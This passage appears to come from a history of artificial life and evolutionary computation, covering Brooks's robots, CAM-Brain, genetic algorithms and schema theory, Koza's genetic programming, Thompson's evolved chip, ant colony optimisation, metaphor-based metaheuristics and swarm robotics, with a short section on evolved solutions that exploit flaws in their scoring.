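These were good experiments, and the poking showed how a body can help a machine perceive. They mostly match the early items on the 1993 chart, but came several years later than planned. Brooks reported first steps towards language, on Kismet rather than Cog, but nothing resembling imagination or the emergence of a mind.

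### Vacuum cleaners and a missing ingredient

The approach did better in business. Brooks helped found iRobot, which launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and went on to sell tens of millions. The early models had no map. They eventually covered most of a floor by spiralling outwards, following walls and turning away from whatever they bumped into. Bedau, the philosopher who defined weak emergence, counts the Roomba among the achievements of "hard" artificial life, the branch that builds physical machines.

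The Roomba supports the modest claim about emergence, since simple reactions were enough for a job that people would pay for. Its later development gives more support to Kirsh. From 2015, iRobot's more expensive models built a map of the home to clean in orderly rows and return to places they had missed. Many research robots had already combined fast reactions with a slower planner, an arrangement that Gat describes. Brooks's original list of levels had also included maps and plans, so the robots departed more from his 1987 argument than from his 1986 design.

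In *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay in Nature, Brooks (2001) wrote that people had labelled both AI and artificial life as failures for not living up to "grandiose promises". In his view, neither field had made anything that a person could confuse with a living organism "for more than an instant". He considered several explanations, including badly chosen settings, models that were too simple and a lack of computing power. He was most interested in the possibility that every model lacked some principle nobody had yet thought of.

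That year Brooks turned from humanoid robots to the difference between living and non-living matter, as he explained in *Beyond Computation* (2002). He was not proposing a mysterious life force, and said he did not mean anything "outside of biology or chemistry". In *Living Machines* (2002), the abstract of a talk, he asked whether researchers were missing something fundamental about how living things are organised.

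Brooks's question was an honest one, and it cast doubt on the approach his own reputation rested on. The idea is hard to test because he could not describe the missing principle, and any failure could count as a sign of it. In AI, later progress supports one of the duller explanations. People now often mistake language models for humans in written conversation, and much of that progress came from far more computing power and data, without a new principle of life. For artificial life the question is still open, since no program or robot yet maintains and reproduces itself as a bacterium does.

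### CAM-Brain

Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve a brain instead of building one behaviour at a time. In 1993, at the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, Japan, he began CAM-Brain, a project to make an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He named the project after the cellular automata machines that would run the brain. In 1994 he described the goal as a million neural modules inside a cellular automaton of a trillion cells, an average of a thousand neurons and a million cells per module. He also spoke of a "brain building" industry worth a trillion dollars within twenty years.

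The first design needed far too many cell states to put into hardware, so in 1996 de Garis and his colleague Felix Gers simplified it. In the new version, a module was a small block of a three-dimensional grid, and a genetic algorithm supplied a string that gave every cell a growth instruction. A few cells started as neurons, and trails of cells grew out from them. When a trail reached a new cell, that cell's instruction determined whether the trail went straight, turned, branched or stopped. Some trails became dendrites, which carry pulses towards a neuron, and others became axons, which carry pulses away. When growth ended, the grid switched to a second rule and began to pass signals. A neuron added up the pulses it received and fired when the total reached a threshold. The genetic algorithm scored each string by how closely its module's output matched the desired output.

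In software simulations, the modules learned several simple tasks. One computed exclusive-or, which gives a 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Another produced a run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s again. A third gave mostly 1s or mostly 0s depending on a switch. Others distinguished between two square waves with different periods, or between horizontal lines and random noise. These are real results for circuits that nobody had drawn, but an engineer could solve any of these tiny problems in minutes.

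Michael Korkin's Colorado company, Genobyte, built a special-purpose machine from 72 reconfigurable chips. He and de Garis designed it to evolve a module in about a second and to run a brain of 64,640 modules with up to about 75 million neurons. The first machine reached ATR in 1999. By then the target had fallen from a billion neurons to less than a tenth of that, and the planned demonstration was a life-sized robot kitten, Robokoneko, controlled by the brain.

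The robot kitten never received an evolved brain. In February 2001, ATR closed the laboratory that housed the project, which had not produced a working robot controller. De Garis had already moved to Starlab, a private research institute in Brussels that bought its own machine, but Starlab went bankrupt that June. He continued the work at universities in Utah and China, and retired in 2010. The stronger evidence against the plan is that after eight years, de Garis had not shown a robot controlled by even a modest number of modules working together. The closures alone prove little, since a bankrupt institute stops its good projects along with its bad ones.

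De Garis thought that earlier neural networks had disappointed largely because they were too small. Igor Aleksander, a British neural network researcher, disagreed, saying that size was not the source of the puzzles. Later results favored de Garis on the general point, since making neural networks much larger improved them enormously. But those networks learn as a whole, with every connection adjusted to improve the final output. CAM-Brain had no such procedure, so people would have to decide what each module should do, write a fitness function for it, and connect the modules by hand.

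That work would have outweighed any time saved by fast hardware. The machine could evolve 64,640 modules in 18 hours, at one second per module. A person who could specify, check and connect ten modules a day would need about 26 working years to handle the same number. A team of a hundred could finish in a few months if its members already knew how to divide a kitten's behaviour into 64,640 separate jobs, but nobody knew how to do this.

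### From parts to wholes

Brooks and de Garis both took small successes as evidence that their methods would lead to a mind, a mistake known as the first-step fallacy. Brooks had stronger evidence, because he tested each new layer on a real robot while the earlier layers were running and so learned whether they could work together. Building levels 0, 1 and part of 2 gave him fair grounds to expect that one more layer of the same sort would work, and the later walking robots confirmed this. But he had little basis for expecting level 5 to reason about objects, because none of the working layers did anything similar.

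De Garis's modules gave less evidence even about the next step, which was getting modules to work together. He evolved each one alone, with clean inputs and a known right answer. In a brain, a module would receive the outputs of other modules, including their mistakes, and it had not evolved with such inputs. A module that told lines from noise showed that the genetic algorithm could find a line detector, but not whether ten modules would work together.

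De Garis could have tested this on a small scale by joining ten modules to steer a simple wheeled robot towards a light, which Grey Walter's tortoises had done with two vacuum tubes. He could then have tried a hundred modules on a harder task. If performance had held up as the number of modules grew, his backers would have had some reason to believe that the robot kitten would work.

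## Genetic algorithms and the promise of automatic invention

De Garis took his search method, the genetic algorithm, from the American computer scientist John Holland. Holland described it in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* and gave a mathematical argument for why it should work. By the 1990s other researchers were using versions of it to design electronic circuits, and some expected it to make invention automatic.

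In its simplest form, the algorithm chooses parents at random, with each string's chance of selection proportional to its score. It recombines them by crossover, which cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps everything after it. If the parents are 11110000 and 00001111 and the cut falls in the middle, the children are 11111111 and 00000000.

If the score is the number of 1s, each of those parents scores four, and one child scores eight because it combines the good first half of one parent with the good second half of the other. According to the building-block hypothesis, genetic algorithms work mainly by finding short, good pieces of a solution and combining them into better solutions.

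Holland described parts of strings with schemas, which are patterns containing wild cards. The schema 11\*\*\*\*\*\* covers every eight-bit string that begins with two 1s. Each eight-bit string belongs to 256 schemas, because every position can either keep its bit or become a wild card, so scoring one string gives a little information about 256 patterns. Holland called this implicit parallelism. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (White, 2014) gives the resulting estimate that a population of *n* long strings can process on the order of *n*³ schemas per generation, or about a million for 100 strings. However, a single score cannot show which of a string's many patterns made it score well.

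### The schema theorem

Holland's theorem gives a lower limit on how many copies of a schema to expect in the next generation. In a version that allows fully for mutation, it states:

E[m(H, t + 1)] ≥ m(H, t) × [f(H, t) / F(t)] × [1 − c × d(H) / (ℓ − 1)] × (1 − u)^o(H)

- H is the schema, and t is the number of the current generation.
- m(H, t) is the number of strings in the population that match H, and E means the expected value.
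- f(H, t) is the average fitness of the strings that match H, and F(t) is the average fitness of the whole population.
- c is the probability of crossover, and u is the probability that mutation flips any given bit.
- ℓ is the length of the strings.
- d(H) is the distance between the first and last fixed positions in H, and o(H) is the number of fixed positions.

Suppose ten strings match 11\*\*\*\*\*\* and are on average 20% fitter than the population. Selection alone would raise their expected number to 12. The two fixed bits are adjacent, so only one of the seven possible cuts separates them. With a crossover probability of 0.7 and a mutation probability of 0.01, the schema theorem guarantees an expected number of at least 10.6. If the pattern were instead 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1, with the same fitness, every cut would separate the fixed bits, and the guarantee would drop to 3.5. Short patterns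 with above-average fitness therefore tend to multiply.

The schema theorem does not prove the building-block hypothesis. Crossover appears in its formula only as a source of damage, and no term describes crossover combining two good patterns. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, illustrates this gap with a needle-in-a-haystack problem. In one such problem, the string 10110100 scores 100 and every other string scores 1. Once the population contains this needle, the schema 10\*\*\*\*\*\* has above-average fitness and multiplies, as the theorem predicts. But every other string that begins with 10 still scores 1, and crossing the needle with another string will usually destroy it.

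The schema theorem holds whether or not the search is finding better solutions. Altenberg showed that a genetic algorithm can beat random search only if fitter parents are more likely than others to have exceptionally fit offspring. That depends on the problem and on how the strings represent it.

White defends schema theory against some of its critics and thinks the building-block hypothesis is vague enough to be true on some readings. Later versions of the theory replace the original inequality with an equation that also counts the schemas crossover creates. One such equation, in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, shows fit schemas forming from fit parts, but no general preference for short schemas. This work supports the idea of combination more than Holland's particular account of it.

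### The Royal Road

Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland himself then tested the hypothesis on a problem they had designed to suit it. The problem used 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of eight 1s earned eight points and an incomplete block earned nothing, so a perfect string scored 64. They called the problem a Royal Road because they expected crossover to join completed blocks and lead the genetic algorithm quickly to the perfect string.

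*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, compares a genetic algorithm with hill climbers, which keep one string and try small changes to it. The simplest, the random-mutation hill climber, flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. Averaged over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations to find the perfect string, and the random-mutation hill climber needed 6,179.

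Two other hill climbers never succeeded within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that these climbers accepted a change only if it raised the score. On the Royal Road, a block with six 1s scores no more than a block with none, so they got stuck almost everywhere. The successful climber also accepted changes that left the score the same, so it drifted until a block happened to fill with 1s. It then kept that block, because any flip inside it would have lowered the score.

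The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of what the researchers called hitchhiking. When a string completes its first block while its second still contains several 0s, its high score earns it many offspring, which inherit the 0s along with the completed block. Soon most of the population has the same bad second block, and better versions have died out. Crossover cannot bring in a good block that no remaining string has. The effect is worst near the completed block because crossover seldom cuts between neighbouring bits.

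The hill climber's speed was predictable. It takes about 301 evaluations to complete one block of eight if every mutation falls inside that block. With eight blocks, more mutations are wasted on finished blocks as the search goes on, so the expected total is 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about 6,500.

Mitchell and colleagues also worked out what a genetic algorithm could do at its best. Their idealised version draws a new random string each time and instantly copies any finished block into a saved string. By their formula, it would need only about 700 evaluations, because any missing block can appear in each new string. It is useless in practice because it must be given the right blocks in advance, but it shows that recombination can help if the population keeps enough variety.

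They therefore designed a harder problem, with 128 bits and smaller rewards for early success, so that a lucky string would not take over the population so fast. The genetic algorithm reached the intermediate stages much sooner than the hill climber, and got to the third of four levels about twice as often. Neither method finished within a million evaluations. Holland helped publish a result that counted against his own theory, and the follow-up identified a condition under which his method did better. Neither result establishes how many real problems meet that condition.

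### Programs that breed

John Koza, a former lottery-company executive who worked at Stanford University, applied the genetic algorithm to computer programs, a method that became known as genetic programming. Others had tried this in the 1980s, but Koza did the most to develop and promote it. Genetic programming represents each program as a tree. In the tree for (x + 1) × y, the multiplication sign is at the top, with x + 1 on one branch and y on the other. Crossover swaps branches between two programs. If (x + 1) × y exchanges its x + 1 for the y × y in x − (y × y), the children are (y × y) × y and x − (x + 1).

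Every branch produces a number, so the child programs always run, although they may do nothing useful. Friedberg's learning machine of 1958 had changed single instructions, but genetic programming can move a working routine from one program to another. In his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, Koza argued that virtually all problems in AI could be recast as a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming could conduct that search successfully. The first claim is easy to accept because a program can express the solution to almost any well-defined problem, but the second needed evidence that the method beat simpler searches.

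In 1995, Kevin Lang compared hill climbing with genetic search on one of Koza's problems, building circuits that compute given logical functions. Hill climbing did better (*Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem*, Lang, 1995). Lang suggested that for this task, pieces of good circuits might have "no special value when transplanted into other individuals". If so, swapping branches amounts to a large random mutation.

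Koza handed out a 24-page rebuttal, *A Response to the ML-95 paper entitled “Hill climbing beats genetic search”* (Koza, 1995), at the conference where Lang's paper appeared. One problem could not settle the matter, but in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, Juels and Wattenberg found that simple hill climbing also matched or beat the published genetic algorithms on two others. One was Koza's 11-multiplexer, in which three input bits specify which of eight other bits the program should output. The other was job-shop scheduling, which means arranging jobs on a set of machines so that everything finishes early.

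These comparisons count against the population and crossover, the parts that were supposed to make genetic search special. They don't count against evolution in the broad sense, because a hill climber also relies on random variation and selection. They also show that a success means little without a baseline. Koza's programs did solve the multiplexer, but a reader who saw only that result could easily have credited crossover.

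### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready generalized the argument in 1997 with their no-free-lunch theorem. They proved that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each is either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems. A searcher who tests A and then B finds a good candidate in six of the eight and fails in the two where both are bad. Testing A and then C also succeeds in six. Choosing the second test based on the result of the first does no better, because across all eight problems the quality of A carries no information about B or C.

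The theorem rules out a search method that is best for every problem, so anyone claiming that genetic algorithms are good at search in general has to specify which problems they mean. It does not show that no method beats random guessing in practice, though people sometimes read it that way. In most of the problems it averages over, the scores are patternless, so moving one wire in a circuit would change its performance as unpredictably as replacing the whole circuit. But a slight change to a real circuit, such as a filter, usually makes it work slightly better or worse, and a search that uses this can beat guessing by a huge margin. The theorem also doesn't imply that genetic algorithms and hill climbers are equal on any particular problem, so experiments like Lang's are still needed to compare them.

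### Patents as a test

Koza wanted a standard of success that did not depend on what AI researchers found impressive. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010), he lists eight criteria, of which a result needs to meet only one. For example, it can match a patented invention, be something a journal would publish regardless of how it was produced, or perform competitively in a contest against people or human-written programs. By 2010 he had counted 76 such results. One was a 1996 rule for the majority problem that outperformed every rule people had written by then, including that of Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin.

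The circuits attracted the most attention. Each run began with a trivial circuit, often a single wire, and evolved programs that grew it by adding components and connections. Software then simulated each finished circuit and scored its behaviour. One task was to design a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first random generation had a single working component, a capacitor that drained some of the signal to ground. The best circuit of the whole run had seven repeated sections, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor in the signal's path. George Campbell had patented this ladder design in 1917.

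Koza's group also produced new designs. They gave their system the specifications of six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and only one of the evolved designs would have infringed the patent it was meant to match. The others either used the same principle in a different structure or worked in a different way. When the group repeated the exercise with six patented lens systems, again only one design would have infringed. In 2005, Koza and two colleagues obtained a patent for evolved controllers and for rules for adjusting controllers that outperformed standard ones.

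This is much better evidence than a lifelike film or a toy problem, because patent examiners had set the standard for reasons unrelated to the research. But some of the criteria are generous. Under one, a result qualifies if it equals something considered an achievement when it first appeared, so a computer in 1996 could pass by reinventing Campbell's 1917 filter. The researchers also knew that a solution existed, had its specification, and could use accurate simulators that Campbell lacked. People still chose which problems were worth solving, which is a large part of invention.

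In 2000, according to an abstract in Koza's *List Of Publications*, genetic programming was "on the threshold of routinely producing human-competitive results" and could become an "invention machine". The abstract of *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* reported 36 such results and stated that the method now produced them routinely. In 2010, Koza predicted a growing number of more complex results as computers became faster.

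Koza's own records give this only partial support. His group achieved 28 human-competitive results by 2002, none of them on its first computer, which it used from 1987 to 1994. A cluster of 1,000 processors, about 13,900 times as fast as that computer, produced 12 between 2000 and 2002. But an earlier machine with about a seventieth of the cluster's speed also produced 12, between 1995 and 2000. The number of results did not rise in proportion to computing power, though Koza could answer that the later designs were more intricate, which a count does not capture.

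Evolutionary methods kept producing human-competitive results, and the Humies, annual awards for such results, have run since 2004. But genetic programming never became the usual way to invent things or write software. Language models trained on human-written code later became able to write programs on request, and some newer systems use them to propose the mutations in an evolutionary search.

### Thompson's chip

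Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what evolution would produce on real hardware, without a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his experiment with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, ideally by holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other.

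An engineer would tell the tones apart with a clock, or with external components that respond at a known speed, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had only 100 cells, in one corner of the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat about a hundred thousand times more slowly, so the cells would have to produce a long delay from very short ones. Many people thought this could not be done.

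The population consisted of 50 strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a circuit. To score a circuit, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. In earlier attempts, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those runs failed because circuits that were slightly sensitive to the tone received no credit for it. With the new score, the search at first got stuck on circuits that merely copied the input to the output, because a quirk of the measuring equipment slightly raised their scores. Thompson then adjusted the formula to give those circuits zero.

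The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant five volts regardless of the input tone. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. At generation 650, the output stayed high for most of the low tone, and by generation 3,500 it looked correct for both tones. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones.

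Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half had any chain of connections leading to the output. He held cells at a constant value one by one, keeping each change if the circuit still worked, until he could hold no more constant. A few cells had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The other cells did not work as ordinary logic either. Designers of digital chips keep transistors fully on or fully off, but the fitness function did not require this, and the evolved circuit used the voltages in between.

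Thompson's evolved circuit was remarkably small, but it depended on the particular piece of silicon where it had evolved. When he loaded it into a different part of the same chip, it performed less well, although further evolution soon repaired it. It was also reliable only over roughly the range of temperatures the chip had been exposed to during the run. A manufacturer could not sell such a design, because each copy might have to be evolved separately. Thompson later obtained sturdier circuits by scoring each candidate on several chips held at different temperatures, instead of on one corner of a single chip.

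### Scores and loopholes

Another Sussex experiment, reported in 2002, went wrong in a similar way. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. Some of their successful circuits were acting as radios, amplifying signals from nearby computers rather than generating their own.

In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues published a collection of such stories, many of which had previously been shared only in conversation. Several concern flaws in simulators. Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on a short runway, using a score that penalised large forces. Some controllers received a perfect score by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and registered as zero, though it would have destroyed the plane.

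In a tournament of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one evolved player won by making moves very far away. Its opponents' programs tried to store a board big enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In another case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and their tests checked whether the output was in order. One evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

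Lehman and his co-authors collected these stories because they were striking, so the stories don't show how often such things happen, only that a high score can be poor evidence of capability. A person landing a plane in a simulator knows what the examiner means by a landing, while an evolutionary algorithm selects only for the score. Thompson's chip and the best of Koza's circuits were also solutions that the designers of the search had not foreseen. Whether people called such a solution creative or a bug depended on whether it still worked outside the test.

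### An antenna in orbit

Genetic algorithms became an ordinary engineering tool for problems where people could score designs quickly and accurately but had no good way to calculate the best one. In antenna design, for example, software can predict how a bent wire will radiate, but working backwards from the desired radiation to the wire's shape is much harder.

Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby, Derek Linden and their colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission with three small satellites. As Koza describes the general approach, each evolved program gives instructions for adding straight pieces of wire at specified lengths and angles. A simulator then calculates how well the antenna would transmit in the required directions. The winning designs looked like badly bent paper clips, and few engineers would have drawn them.

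After the team produced its first antenna, NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, so the antenna had to cover different directions. The researchers revised the fitness function, ran the search again, and had a new prototype in about a month. They also built and measured the designs before anyone relied on them, which guarded against the kind of loophole Feldt had found. The satellites carried the evolved antennas into orbit in March 2006.

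## Ant algorithms and robot swarms

In the 1980s, computer animators found it tedious to draw a separate flight path for every bird in a flock, and the birds tended to collide. Craig Reynolds, who worked at the computer company Symbolics, instead gave each simulated bird, or "boid", its own steering rules, so that order could arise without central control. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) lists three rules in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them.

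### Flocking

The rules often conflict. Reynolds first averaged the accelerations they produced, which worked until a boid met an obstacle. If one rule produced a hard left turn and another a hard right, the two cancelled out and the boid flew straight on. He then limited each boid's total acceleration and allocated it to the most urgent rule first. For example, with a limit of 1, if collision avoidance requires 0.7 and speed matching requires 0.5, speed matching gets only the remaining 0.3 and the third rule gets nothing.

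In an early version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, so a scattered flock rushed inwards all at once. When Reynolds limited each boid to its neighbours, the motion looked natural, and a flock could split around a pillar. The flock moved better when each boid had less information, which is a good argument for local rules. But Reynolds still guided the flock by supplying a target, which he could move along a planned route ahead of it.

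Reynolds wrote that real flocks give a "strong impression of intentional, centralized control". His film showed that three local rules can produce the same impression, but not that birds follow those rules. Reynolds admitted that the model's validity was hard to measure and suggested that biologists compare simulated flocks with natural ones.

Some biologists later did this with insects. In 2007 the science journalist Carl Zimmer wrote about Iain Couzin's research on swarms. John Horgan, a critic of the Santa Fe Institute, wondered whether Zimmer was only then discovering the complexity science of the 1990s. Zimmer replied in *That Old Time Complexity* (2007) that the boids "didn't correspond precisely to any real species", whereas Couzin's group had watched real animals, worked out their rules and tested the predictions. Mormon crickets march to avoid being eaten by the crickets behind them,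 while locusts, Zimmer wrote, simply try to move together.

That contrast lasted about a year. In 2008 Couzin's group reported that cannibalism also drives young desert locusts, and in 2025 it found that locusts do not simply align with their neighbours, as many flocking models assume. These corrections support Zimmer's case by showing that observations could overturn the models. Horgan still had a point about human societies, which were his interest, and we can learn very little about them from locusts.

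Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in robotics in 1989 to describe simulated groups of simple, nearly identical robots with no central controller and no shared clock. Their paper, *Swarm Intelligence in Cellular Robotic Systems*, appeared in print in 1993. Other researchers applied "swarm" to so many things that Beni, in *From Swarm Intelligence to Swarm Robotics*, called the terminology "somewhat confusing". People now use the word even for groups of language-model agents, so readers can infer little from it about who or what is in control.

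### Ant colony optimisation

Ants returning from food lay a chemical called pheromone, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source with two bridges of equal length. The ants chose at random at first, but one bridge by chance collected slightly more pheromone, which attracted more ants, which laid more pheromone. Eventually the whole colony used that bridge. Over repeated trials, the colony settled on each bridge about half the time, so its agreement didn't show that it had found a better route.

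When one bridge was much longer, the ants usually settled on the short one. Ants that happened to take it got back sooner, so its trail had a head start. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, give a formula that fits the ants' behaviour. If m₁ ants have used the first bridge and m₂ the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

p₁ = (m₁ + k)^h / [(m₁ + k)^h + (m₂ + k)^h]

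The best fit is k ≈ 20 and h ≈ 2. With these values, after ten ants have crossed the first bridge and none the second, the next ant takes the first with probability 900/1,300, or 69%.

In the early 1990s, Marco Dorigo turned this into a search method and tried it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Simulated ants each build a complete trip, one city at a time. An ant in city i moves to an unvisited city j with probability

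p(i, j) = τ(i, j)^α × η(i, j)^β / Σ [τ(i, l)^α × η(i, l)^β]

When all the ants have finished, the program updates the pheromone on each road:

τ(i, j) ← (1 − ρ) × τ(i, j) + Σ Q / L(k)

- τ(i, j) is the pheromone on the road between i and j, and η(i, j) is 1 divided by the road's length.
- α and β set how much pheromone and length matter. The first sum runs over every city l that the ant has not yet visited.
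- ρ is the share of pheromone that evaporates in each round.
- L(k) is the length of ant k's whole trip, and Q is a constant. The second sum runs over the ants that used the road.

In a simple example, 30 ants choose between two paths, of lengths 1 and 2. Each path starts with 15 units of pheromone, and half the pheromone on each path evaporates every round. Q and α are 1, and β is 0, so the ants ignore length when choosing a path. In the first round, about 15 ants take each path. Each ant deposits 1 unit divided by the length of its trip, so the ants add 15 units to the short path and 7.5 to the long one. With the 7.5 units left on each path after evaporation, the short path now has 22.5 units and the long one has 15.

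In the second round, an ant therefore takes the short path with probability 22.5/37.5, or 60%, so about 18 ants take it and 12 take the long one. After evaporation and new deposits, the short path has 29.25 units and the long one 13.5, which raises the probability to 68% even though no ant has compared the two paths.

The program measures the length of each finished trip and uses it to set the pheromone deposit, which no real ant could do. *The Ant System* (Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni, 1996) also tested two versions in which ants laid pheromone at every step without waiting for the trip's total length, but these performed worse and researchers dropped them. The two most successful later versions were even less like real ants. They let only the best ant reinforce its trail at the end of each round, so a central program has to compare every trip.

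The simulated ants also remember where they have been and, when β is above zero, prefer nearby cities. If α is zero, the ants ignore pheromone and favour short roads, which is enough to find passable trips. Pheromone helps them find better ones, but it can also stop the search from finding new trips when every ant repeats the same one.

In 1996, Dorigo and colleagues conceded that specialised algorithms could beat their ant algorithm on some problems, and recommended it for unusual variants that those algorithms could not handle. This modest claim, which involved no prediction about minds, has held up well.

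### Wolves, moths and bats

The success of ant algorithms encouraged imitation. In 1997 the optimisation researcher Fred Glover joked that nobody had yet based a method on bees. One appeared in 2004, and two more followed in the next two years. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, describes a "tsunami" of methods based on fireflies, frogs, cuckoos, flowing water and the expansion of empires. The inventors of these methods nearly always reported excellent results.

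Sörensen's main example, harmony search, takes its vocabulary from jazz. A candidate solution is a "harmony", each number in it is a "note", and the stored candidates are the "harmony memory". The method combines stored candidates, changes some of the numbers, and keeps a new candidate if it is better than a stored one. In 2010 Dennis Weyland argued that harmony search was a special case of evolution strategies, a type of evolutionary algorithm from the early 1970s. Zong Woo Geem, who created harmony search, replied that he had looked on Wikipedia and had not found the structure Weyland described. Over the next two years, the number of Google Scholar results for "harmony search" rose from about 500 to almost 3,000.

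Comparing such methods with something simple is a better test. Sörensen and a colleague reviewed the methods that researchers had applied to designing water pipe networks. One method took almost seven pages to explain, but none did better than a procedure that can be explained in a paragraph.

Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, analysed six of the most popular methods, whose original papers had almost 28,000 citations in total. They rewrote each one in ordinary mathematical terms and compared it with older methods. The antlion algorithm used the ideas of evolution strategies, and the other five used those of particle swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995. In that method, each candidate solution is a moving point. At every step it keeps some of its speed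 and moves towards the best position it has found and the best its neighbours have found.

The grey wolf optimiser labels the three best candidates the alpha, beta and delta wolves. For every candidate, it calculates one point from each of these three and moves the candidate to the average of the points. A 2011 version of particle swarm optimisation averages three points in much the same way. The first version of the wolf method tended to get stuck, so its inventors added large random movements that shrink over time, and explained these as wolves spreading out to look for better prey. The moth method was inspired by the way moths spiral fatally around a lamp, but a search that did this would get stuck too, so the method includes a mechanism to prevent it.

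Camacho-Villalón and colleagues concluded that the six methods contain no new idea. This is slightly too strong, since they found no earlier particle swarm method with exactly the moth method's rule for pairing candidates. But similar ranking rules were common, and a small variation hardly justifies a new animal metaphor. Dorigo has an obvious interest in distinguishing his ant algorithms from their imitators, but anyone can check the equations.

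A new metaphor could pass for a new method partly because some earlier metaphors had led to new methods. Simulated annealing, a search method from 1983 inspired by the slow cooling of metal, sometimes accepts a worse solution, but does so less often as a "temperature" falls. This idea was useful, and so was the pheromone in ant algorithms. Later authors copied the form of the papers that introduced these methods, beginning with a natural process and naming every part of the algorithm after something in it. Reviewers who did not translate the names back into standard terms could easily miss that they already knew the algorithm.

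Sörensen complains that journals made this worse by preferring papers that beat earlier scores to papers that explained why a method worked. An author could choose a few easy problems, compare the new method with poorly tuned old ones, and adjust it until it scored higher. Some authors even tuned the starting value of the random number generator. Others cited the no-free-lunch theorem, arguing that there is always room for another method because none is best for every problem. But the theorem gives no reason to think that a method based on wolves will be good at any particular problem.

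*History of metaheuristics* (2018) predicted that science would "ultimately prevail" over these methods. In 2022 more than 90 researchers signed an open letter asking journal editors to stop publishing papers that offered only a new metaphor. In *Beyond metaphors* (2026), Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo report that the total has since passed 500 and is still growing. They would rather have software assemble search methods from tested components, and they cite experiments in which language models write new ones. That would remove the need for metaphors, but the new methods will still need fair comparisons with old ones.

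### Robots that hold on to each other

From 2001 to 2005, the European Union funded the Swarm-bots project, led by Dorigo, to try similar ideas on real machines, which can slip or lose their signal, unlike simulated ants. Its robots, the s-bots, were about 12 centimetres across, with tracks, wheels, a camera and a gripper for holding an object or another robot. The project used whole robots as its simple parts, whereas Brooks had combined simple behaviours in one robot.

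*The SWARM-BOTS Project* (Dorigo, Tuci and colleagues, 2005) explains how connected robots came to move in the same direction. Each had a sensor between its upper body and its tracks. If three robots pulled north and a fourth drove east, the fourth's sensor detected a pull away from its heading, and a small neural network turned its tracks in response. The robots didn't need to send messages because their connected bodies added up the forces. An evolutionary algorithm had set the network's connections in simulation, and the same network also worked for larger groups and other formations.

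One robot started the joining by switching on red lights, and others approached and gripped it. They then lit up too and attracted more. CORDIS's *Self-assembling robots* reports that the researchers evolved the controller with at most five simulated robots before moving it to real ones. The controller had only 15 connection weights, according to the Swarm-bots project. Joining up could be useful. *Self-assembly on Demand in a Group* shows robots crossing a 2-centimetre hill separately but linking together to cross a 5-centimetre one.

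While running, the robots coordinated using only what each could sense, but they had acquired this ability through centralized training. To evolve robots that gathered in one place, the simulator scored each group by its robots' average distance from the group's centre, which no robot could measure. The researchers also gave every robot in a group the same controller.

The Swarm-bots project's *Project summary* set a target of 30 to 35 robots, with at least 20 to be used in tests of some abilities. In the main scenario, the robots had to find a heavy object, form a chain to mark the way to a goal, and drag the object there. Twelve real robots completed this task, well short of the planned number but more than de Garis's robot kitten ever achieved on real hardware.

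### A thousand Kilobots

At Harvard, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal used a large number of small robots called Kilobots. Each was about 3 centimetres wide, contained about $14 worth of parts, and moved by vibrating on stiff legs. A Kilobot could exchange infrared messages with others up to 10 centimetres away and use the signal's strength to estimate their distance, but it could not tell which direction a signal came from. *Programmable Self-assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm* (2014) describes how 1,024 Kilobots arranged themselves into shapes.

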